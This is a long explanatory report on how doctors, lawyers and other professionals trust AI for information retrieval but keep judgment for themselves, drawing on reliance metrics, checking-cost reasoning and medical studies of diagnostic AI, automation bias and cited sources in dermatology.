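# How professionals trust AI to find information but not to judge, and what this means for human oversight

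## Retrieval, judgment and what it means to trust AI correctly

Selective trust in artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output for some kinds of task and refusing it for others. Doctors, lawyers, judges, scientists and engineers generally let AI search, summarise and collect information, but make the diagnosis, ruling or choice of research direction themselves. This division affects human oversight, in which a person checks, corrects and approves AI output and answers for the result. That person can catch only the errors they look for and can recognise.

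The pattern is clear in professional services such as accounting, law and consulting. In research at King's College London, reported in April 2026, Solon and McBurney interviewed senior managers and partners at 11 firms, some global and some small. Many interviewees described a "20-60-20 rule", in which people do the first 20% of a task, AI does the next 60%, and people do the last 20%. People start by framing the problem, which includes writing and ordering the prompts, and finish by assessing the AI's output. The main reason interviewees gave for this split was that large language models still hallucinate, producing false statements in fluent prose. They also said that the models lack a grasp of context, and that clients pay for human insight and accountability.

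The interviewees sell judgment, and some of their arguments seem to reflect that interest. Several said that if human judgment were unnecessary, software companies would already have made their firms obsolete. The interviews show how firms describe their work, but not how often the AI was wrong or how carefully anyone did the last fifth of the work. Still, unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain their caution. The UK government's *AI Adoption Plan* puts the use of employer-provided AI in professional and business services at 64%, compared with 38% nationally, and describes much of that use as doing the same work faster.

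A retrieval task involves finding, extracting or summarising information from a source, while a judgment task involves weighing information to reach a conclusion or make a choice. A doctor who asks for all trials of a blood thinner in patients with kidney disease is asking for retrieval. Deciding whether a particular 80-year-old with kidney disease and a history of falls should take the drug requires judgment. In law, finding the appeal decisions that interpret a clause of a tenancy statute is retrieval, and deciding whether a particular landlord broke the clause is judgment.

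Many tasks mix retrieval and judgment. A one-page summary of twenty trials omits most of their content, and choosing what to omit requires a view of what matters. Before radiotherapy, staff must outline the tumour on a scan, which involves both extracting information from the image and deciding where the tumour ends. One oncologist in King's College London's *Healthcare professionals welcome AI in cancer treatment* was happy to hand this work over: "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps." The line between retrieval and judgment depends partly on which work a profession regards as its own.

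### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Trust is a person's belief that an AI output is good enough to use. Reliance is whether the person then adopts, changes or rejects that output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a bank adviser to illustrate that trust does not always determine reliance. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

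Experiments also show a gap between how much people say they rely on AI and how much they actually do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reported reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Professionals' survey responses that they would never let AI decide are therefore weak evidence of what they do when given a recommendation.

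Calibrated reliance means relying on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one way to miss it, and ignoring good advice is the other. To measure both failures, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first on their own, then see the AI's answer, then answer again. From the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, they calculate two shares:

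- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans for a fracture, yes or no, under this procedure. The numbers are invented.

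| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

RAIR is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and RSR is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Alone, the radiologist would have been right on 72 scans and the AI on 80. With the AI's advice, the radiologist is right on 77, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the AI. Perfectly calibrated reliance would have given 92 correct readings.

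The 68 scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed from the start count towards neither share, because we can't tell whose answer the radiologist was relying on. Including them makes the result look better than it is. A cruder measure, the share of correct AI answers that the radiologist's final answer matches, is 85% here (68 of 80), although the radiologist accepted only 8 of the AI's 20 correct suggestions for changing an answer.

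RAIR and RSR mean little separately. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random in 30% of disagreements scores about 30% on RAIR and 70% on RSR. Both pairs of scores add up to about 100%, and only a higher sum indicates that someone can tell good advice from bad.

In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, using a selection on which the AI was wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants kept their own answer about 70% of the time when it was wrong and 72% of the time when it was right, which looks more like stubbornness than discernment. On their own they were right on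 only 55.5% of the reviews, so they had little basis for judging the AI's advice.

A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their RAIR was 38.9% and their RSR 69.5%, a modest sign that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Their behaviour changed even though average trust barely differed between the groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Explanations do not reliably have this effect. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

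All such figures require a known right answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have none. The same is true of much of what judges and senior doctors decide. The figures are also limited by who took part in the studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used laypeople or crowd workers.

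### When checking pays

Nobody can rely on AI only when it is right without some means of finding out when it is wrong. Checkability is how cheaply and surely a person can do that, and a short calculation shows why it matters so much. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, L the loss if the error goes undetected, d the chance that a check finds the error, and c the cost of the check. Accepting the output unchecked costs p × L on average. Checking costs c, plus the loss from the errors that slip through, (1 − d) × p × L. Checking is the cheaper course when

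d × p × L > c

Suppose an AI supplies references for a legal brief and 2% of them are wrong (p = 0.02). A wrong reference takes 500 minutes to put right after filing (L = 500), while looking one up takes 5 minutes and always shows whether it is right (c = 5, d = 1). The left side is 1 × 0.02 × 500 = 10 minutes, which exceeds 5, so the lawyer should check each reference even though 98% are correct. The calculation leaves out the time spent correcting errors before filing and dealing with false alarms, both of which would add to c.

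Now suppose the AI recommends settling a lawsuit. To check this, the lawyer has to read the file and weigh the same considerations independently, which might take 300 minutes. If the lawyer disagrees with the AI, it is still unclear which of them is wrong, so d might be 0.5. With p and L as before, the check has an expected benefit of 5 minutes but takes 300. The loss would have to exceed 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours of work, for the check to be worthwhile. Some lawsuits have stakes that large, but a check that repeats the task uses up the time the AI was supposed to save.

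When checking isn't worth the time, the professional can either accept the output as it stands or do the work personally. Doing it personally takes w minutes and carries the professional's own error rate, q. It is the better choice when (p − q) × L exceeds w, meaning that the AI's higher error rate, p, would do more harm than the extra work. Refusing to delegate judgment can therefore be sensible, but it depends on an estimate of p, which is hard to learn for judgment tasks. A lawyer who looks up fifty references learns roughly how often the AI gets them wrong, but can't learn this from fifty settlement recommendations because most of them are never clearly tested.

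Schemmer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect. The most accurate policy is then to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never follow it if it is worse. In the terms above, d is zero, and case-by-case review does not improve accuracy.

Whether a task is retrieval or judgment is a fairly good proxy for how often the AI is wrong and how easily a professional can check its answer, but there are plenty of exceptions. Opening a case that an AI has cited takes minutes, but finding out whether its search missed an important case means searching again, so omissions in a retrieval task can be as hard to check as a judgment. Some judgments are also easy to check. The suggestion that a patient's tiredness comes from an underactive thyroid is a diagnostic judgment, and a routine blood test provides strong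 evidence for or against it. A professional who goes only by the kind of task will accept some summaries too readily and reject some judgments that would have been easy to test.

People seem to weigh effort against stakes in roughly this way. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake would mean sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are only classifying the sentiment of a tweet.

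### What earlier experiments found

Psychologists were studying reluctance to follow algorithms well before language models were used in offices. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which students and online workers made forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would later perform. Participants then chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. The model was better throughout, and its forecasts of student performance correlated with the outcomes at .53, against .16 for the human forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the model do better, and they too were among the least likely to choose it.

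Participants became less confident in the model after seeing its errors in all four studies that tested this, but they became less confident in the human after seeing the human's larger errors in only one. In the checking rule, this means they raised p and mostly left q unchanged.

People can be quite receptive to advice from an algorithm before they see it make mistakes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them the advice "163 pounds", and let them revise their guess. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people.

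In a further experiment, 70 US national security professionals and 301 laypeople recruited online estimated the same weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would trigger its exit from the European Union by a given date. Unlike the laypeople, the professionals heavily discounted all advice, whatever its source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. The accuracy result rests on just three events, and the advice for one of them was badly off, giving a 12% chance to something that happened. Since the professionals also discounted human advice, confidence in their own judgment probably explains as much of this as distrust of machines.

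Trust also depends on the nature of the task, or at least on how people perceive it. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) distinguished objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which are open to interpretation and draw on opinion or intuition. They ran advertisements for financial and dating advice. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6% when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. In another experiment, participants all forecast a stock index, but the researchers varied how they described the task and how human-like the algorithm seemed. When the algorithm seemed less human-like, reliance on it averaged 0.41 if stock prices were described as driven by numerical indicators and 0.22 if they were described as driven by feelings. The difference disappeared among participants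 who had first read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, with averages of 0.40 and 0.36. The forecast was equally checkable in every version, so this part of the distrust cannot reflect error or the effort of checking.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis that Qin, Lu and colleagues published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2025, covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), people prefer AI to humans only when they see it as more capable and see no need for personalisation, meaning attention to someone's unique circumstances. The paper's supplement reports the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers showing a preference for AI and each dimension split at its median. The effect was 0.20 where perceived capability was high and the need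 for personalisation low, −0.36 where both were high, −0.40 where capability was low and the need for personalisation high, and −0.70 where both were low.

Qin, Lu and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how analytical and how emotional they were, but this did not predict where people would favour AI. That fits the idea that the type of task is a proxy for some other factor. Personalisation and checkability are different factors, however, and the concern for personalisation comes mostly from the person a decision affects. A patient may want a human to look at a mole in order to be seen as an individual, while the dermatologist has other reasons to hesitate, such as liability and the consequences of missing a melanoma.

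On average the aversion is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants across two decades of consumer research and estimated it at −0.21. They describe it as dependent on context and changing fast. The studies in the *Psychological Bulletin* analysis date from 2022 or earlier. Their participants reacted to statistical models, robots and descriptions of algorithms, and hardly any of them could have used a language model at work every day.

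## Physicians: literature summaries before diagnosis

US doctors have taken up AI much faster for summarising medical research than for diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Of these, 39% said they used AI in their practice to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. The share using it for assistive diagnosis, in which AI suggests what a patient might have, rose only from 12% to 17%. The two uses were almost equally common in 2024, so unfamiliarity with AI in general can't explain the gap that has opened since.

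In the survey, physicians also said when they expected to start each use of AI. The last column below gives the share who already used AI this way or expected to within the year, among physicians who considered the use relevant to their practice.

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 | Using or expecting to within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | 70% |
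| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% | 65% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% | 64% |
| Billing codes, medical charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | 57% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | 50% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% | 45% |

The last column covers a narrower group, so subtracting the 2026 figures from it does not give the share of new users. Diagnosis still comes last of the seven on both measures. Yet physicians seem to think AI could help with diagnosis, since they expected its greatest benefits to be in diagnostic ability and work efficiency.

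Physicians draw a similar line for their patients. Many thought it was helpful for patients to ask AI general questions about health and medications, but preferred that patients not use AI for anything requiring clinical judgement. Nearly half would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. There is good reason to be stricter with patients, since they have much less knowledge to help them check such an interpretation.

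### Forming a view before asking

Doctors who use AI heavily describe the boundary rather differently. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in south-west Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI daily or several times a week. They most often used it to generate differential diagnoses, the lists of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They did this mostly with free apps on their own devices, and seven said their practice had no AI built into its systems. The AMA's survey asked what doctors had incorporated into their practice, so it could easily have missed such use.

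The trainees therefore let AI contribute to diagnosis but not make the decision, which 14 of the 17 explicitly said remained with the physician. "So I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. They typically worked out their own view and then asked the model to confirm or challenge it. Some turned to AI because they had nobody else to ask. A hospital doctor can call a senior colleague, but a GP often works alone.

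A doctor who forms a view before consulting the AI can notice when the AI's answer differs. This helps less if the doctor mainly wants reassurance, like the trainee who said they "really just want it confirmed". Telling the model what the doctor thinks can also change its answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports simulations with 21 models. In every case, adding context from expert clinicians made the correct diagnosis more likely to appear among the model's top three, and adding misleading context from a clinician made it less likely. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should probably give the model the findings but not the suspected diagnosis.

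Accuracy may not depend on the doctor forming an opinion first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors received the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

Most of the trainees had encountered hallucinations, and three admitted that an AI answer had strongly influenced them or nearly had. They checked answers against guidelines and their own medical knowledge. One trainee pointed out that spotting an error takes some knowledge. Doctors who know little about a problem therefore have the most reason to ask AI about it and are the least likely to notice an error. The interviews can't show how often this leads to mistakes, because they record only how a small group of volunteers think they use AI.

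### Correct summaries that doctors trust less

Doctors don't always trust AI with summaries either. When a patient leaves hospital, the next doctor depends on a discharge summary of what happened and what should follow. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. In each pair, a physician wrote one summary and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the other from the notes in the patient's electronic record. Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair without being told which was which.

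The AI's and the physicians' summaries both received a median score of 5 out of 5 for correctness, with no significant difference. But both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries for routine clinical use, and only 85.3% of the AI's. They both rejected nine AI summaries and none of the physicians'.

Some of the lower trust was deserved rather than prejudice against AI, because the AI summaries were less complete. Their median completeness score was 4.5, against 5 for the physicians' summaries, and they averaged 124 words, against 204. Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, most often because they omitted the course of the illness or the plan for managing it. A summary that omits the treatment plan can be unsafe even if every sentence in it is true. Some of the lower trust may also have been a reaction to style. In earlier work by the same group,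 clinicians could usually tell which summaries came from AI, although in that work they trusted the two kinds about equally.

The raters did not have the full patient records, so they could judge whether a summary was consistent and plausible but could not check each statement against the notes. They may therefore have missed errors in both versions. The hospital now routinely uses the AI's text as a draft that clinicians must review and edit. A doctor who treated the patient can spot a missing operation far more easily than one who receives the summary later.

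### How well AI diagnoses on its own

Whether doctors are right to be more cautious about diagnosis depends partly on how good AI is at it. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of a paper in *Science* in October 2026, showed one of the largest reported gaps between AI and doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the design. The researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive, into a step-by-step exercise.

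A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each step they can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only when asked. If the file contains no result for a requested test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because answering "not available" would reveal that the test was not part of the expected workup. Another language model then grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means treatment would be largely unchanged.

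MAI-DxO is a method for running an existing language model on these cases. The model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the panel's work. The exercise tests more of a diagnostician's judgment than an exam question would, because deciding what to find out next is a large part of the job.

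According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases in the *Science* study. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The 21 generalists in the 2025 version scored 20%, but Nori and colleagues had barred them from using search engines because the published cases are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that textbooks and colleagues are core resources of medical practice. The 2026 results partly answer this objection, since physicians scored 14 percentage points higher with references but were still 47 points behind. The objection about colleagues stands, because hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists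 or a team, and the study included neither.

Much of the AI's advantage comes from its language models. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and 81.9% when run as a MAI-DxO panel. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *Science* study, also attributes much of the improvement to better models. Doctors may therefore be able to get much of this diagnostic ability from a general-purpose chatbot.

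### What simulated cases leave out

The gatekeeper gives reliable answers in clinical language. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be embarrassed by it, and a doctor has to examine the patient to find out whether the abdomen is tender. The exercise tests whether someone knows which finding to ask for, but not whether they can obtain it. It also ends with the diagnosis, so it can't show whether patients would have recovered sooner.

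Nori and colleagues note that they could not measure false positives because none of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless condition. A high score on these cases therefore doesn't show how often an AI system would suspect serious disease in people who don't have it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people see a GP about tiredness and 10 of them have a serious disease. If the system identifies all 10 but also suspects serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it raises about 50 false alarms, and five out of six people it sends for further tests don't need them.

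The size of the AI's lead also depends on how researchers set up the test. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists recent comparisons between doctors and AI. In one, by Ferber and colleagues, physicians correctly diagnosed 78.1% of 311 emergency cases and the AI 87.8%. The AI's lead was about 10 points, compared with 33 on Microsoft's emergency cases. Ferber and colleagues' cases covered only eight diagnoses, which probably made them easier for both doctors and AI.

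Evidence from real patient records points the same way, though the sample is small. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026, OpenAI's o1 model and physicians gave second opinions on 76 emergency patients. Using what was known at triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one close to it for 67.1% of patients, against 55.3% for the physicians, a difference of nine patients. The model worked only from text and had no contact with the patients.

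One case from that study combined retrieval with judgment. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) recounts that the model found a history of lupus in a patient's records and correctly suggested that lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the illness. This diagnosis depended on finding an old entry in the file, which a doctor could have confirmed within minutes.

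### What doctors do with the advice

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 study in which Goh and colleagues tested whether access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, helps physicians diagnose. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources and half could not. Answers were scored on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

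Two trials published in 2025 found larger benefits. McDuff and colleagues had 20 internists diagnose 302 of the *New England Journal*'s cases and counted how often the right disease was among their ten suggestions. Goh and colleagues ran a second trial on management, meaning what to do next for the patient. The last column below shows how much the AI's help raised doctors' scores, as a share of the AI's own lead over unaided doctors. For the 2024 trial this is (76 − 74) / (92 − 74), or 11%.

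| Trial | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of AI's lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis, ten suggestions | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

Doctors with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of these trials. *AI Consilium* reports that the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also found no automatic advantage over AI alone. The doctors' own knowledge apparently added little that the AI lacked, at least on written cases.

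The management result does not fit the idea that doctors accept retrieval and refuse judgment. Choosing a treatment requires judgment, yet doctors with GPT-4 closed about 91% of the AI's 8-point lead over doctors without it. They also took longer over the cases, perhaps because they considered its suggestions carefully. The 91% is a rough figure, because the trial used only five cases and the AI's lead was small.

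The 2024 result doesn't prove that doctors ignored good advice. The trial compared separate groups of doctors and did not record what each would have answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, so we can't calculate RAIR. Some doctors may have read the right diagnosis and rejected it, while others may never have asked GPT-4 a question that produced it.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's actual recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

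The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the difference on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the AI and had been taught to question it, but many still made mistakes by following it. They might well have said, as the German trainees did, that they make the decisions themselves.

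The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the drop may come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline without advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and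 from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Doctors using a reasonably accurate AI would meet bad advice less often than in these experiments. In a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI system developed by Google. The cardiologists usually caught these hallucinations, and those working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they failed to notice.

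The review of AI in medical education reports that people become more likely to defer to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify, whereas a careful user would become less likely to do so. Providing sources with the answer does not fully solve this problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that physicians in dermatology were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it.

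### The doctors' case for keeping the diagnosis

Doctors have reasons to be cautious about AI even when it is accurate on prepared cases. Štajduhar (2026), in *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, argues that a patient's record may be incomplete. The patient may have stopped taking a medicine without anyone writing it down, and an experienced doctor may notice the gap and ask. Štajduhar sees a more immediate role for AI in preparing documents and sifting long records, where a clinician can review and correct the draft.

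AI systems can ask questions too. In a 2025 study by Tu and colleagues, included in the *Nature Medicine* comment's table, a Google model and 20 primary care physicians each interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. The model's first-choice diagnosis was right in 78% of scenarios and the physicians' in 66%. This weakens the claim that AI can only work from what someone else has collected. But the interviews took place by text chat, which was unfamiliar to the physicians and ruled out a physical examination. The actors' scripts also contained the relevant facts, which a real patient may not know.

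Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that would be closer to ordinary practice. EconoTimes reports that patients there will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. This should help show how much of the AI's lead remains when patients, rather than a gatekeeper, provide the answers.

Doctors also have to consider how bad an error would be, because a system that is right more often can still do more harm if its mistakes are worse. NOHARM, a benchmark in the *Nature Medicine* comment, uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. Across 31 language models, recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Models' safety was only moderately correlated with their scores on other medical and AI benchmarks.

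That may help to explain a finding in *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 37 physicians rated analyses of clinical cases by AI models and by other physicians. The physicians saw models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but each further gain in score made less difference. They may have been underrating the best models, or, beyond some point, higher scores may no longer reflect the qualities that doctors look for in clinical reasoning.

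The doctor's ability to act as a safety check is also in doubt. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, point out that clinicians are likely to consult AI on complex or ill-defined problems, where they have most reason to doubt their own judgment. A chatbot rarely challenges a doctor's reasoning the way a colleague might, with a raised eyebrow or a follow-up question. Its fluent answer can make the doctor feel that the uncertainty has gone when nothing has been resolved. On this view, leaving the final decision to the doctor protects patients only if the doctor knows enough to disagree with the AI.

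Liability can also make doctors reluctant to follow AI advice, apart from any doubts about its accuracy. In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors said validation of safety and efficacy was important for adopting AI, and a clear framework for who is liable for errors was among their top regulatory priorities. An error can expose the doctor to legal action as well as harm the patient. Doctors who expect more blame for following a wrong AI recommendation than for making the same mistake themselves may turn down advice that would help patients on average, even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is.

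## Dermatologists: how cited sources change their decisions

Citing sources is a common safeguard in medical AI. The system searches guidelines and textbooks and displays the passages behind its answer so doctors can check them. This seems to suit doctors who trust AI to find evidence but want to draw their own conclusions. In August 2026, Chanda and colleagues reported an experiment on what doctors do with such sources. Unlike the 2024 trial of GPT-4, the experiment recorded each doctor's answer before and after they saw the AI's.

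The participants were 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. The AI system was CORA, which the researchers built to answer dermatology questions from clinical guidelines and a standard textbook. Every question followed the same steps:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
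2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited.
3. The physician rated each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer.
4. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers told physicians to rate support separately from whether they thought CORA was right. The researchers also hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook so that a famous name could not influence the ratings. Physicians were not supposed to look anything up elsewhere and never learned whether CORA's answers were correct.

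The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians closed about 71% of the gap between their initial accuracy and CORA's. As in the earlier trials, doctors with AI did not outscore the AI alone.

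The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look might explain some of the improvement. It probably explains little, because all 110 corrections came on questions that CORA had answered correctly. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA both started out wrong, no physician found the right answer.

### When a source seems to support the answer

The physicians had a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%. These add up to 129%, well above the 100% that random switching would give, so the physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But their success depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported CORA's answer.

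| Physician's rating of the sources | Adopted correct advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. When physicians saw support, they adopted 77% of the correct advice but also gave up 65% of their own right answers when the advice was wrong. The second figure is based on only 23 decisions, so the gap between the two could be due to chance.

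Rating the sources gave physicians some protection. In these disagreements, they found support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, so almost half of the wrong answers still looked well founded. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. For example, a guideline might confirm that a drug treats the patient's condition but not that it is safe in pregnancy.

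The physicians rejected correct advice more often than they gave in to wrong advice. They turned down correct advice 61 times, including 33 times when they saw no support for it, and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. They also changed six right answers that CORA had agreed with. Answers with poor sources were less likely to be right, but CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where the physicians saw no support. If they had followed CORA in all 219 disagreements, they would have got 171 right instead of 141. Exam questions can't show which kind of mistake would do patients more harm.

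### How far the dermatology result reaches

The finding about wrong advice is based on 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers also did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have rated its sources as more supportive. Physicians who were unsure about a question may also have been more likely both to see support in the sources and to defer to CORA. Either effect would produce similar results even if the citations persuaded nobody. Chanda and colleagues propose separating these effects by pairing right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

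The questions came from medical exams and similar benchmarks, and the study used only the 45.5% for which CORA's search had found what it classed as sufficient material. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weights model that a clinic can download and run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. CORA scored 93.0% on the benchmark when it used OpenAI's GPT-5 instead. A stronger model would give doctors fewer wrong answers to resist, but the experiment can't show whether they would resist the remaining ones any better.

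Exam questions may also make CORA look more reliable than it would be with unusual patients. The researchers also tested it on case reports published after the models' training data ended, where it had to write a diagnosis or other short answer instead of choosing from a list. The Llama version got 62.2% right and the GPT-5 version 80.5%. Wrong answers with plausible sources could be more common in such cases, which are also the ones a doctor is most likely to look up.

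### Why finding sources involves judgment

A source passes through several rounds of selection before a physician sees it. In CORA, a language model plans the search, and the system retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query. If the model classifies the results as insufficient, it rewords the query and searches again, up to twice. Another model ranks all the retrieved passages, and the top ten go to Llama-4 Scout, which picks an answer and lists the passages it used. Physicians in the experiment saw at most five cited passages per question, because the researchers excluded questions with more.

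These steps determine which material counts as relevant, what comes first and what is left out. If the system writes a summary, it also determines how the evidence is framed. Retrieval already involves some of the judgment that doctors want to keep for themselves.

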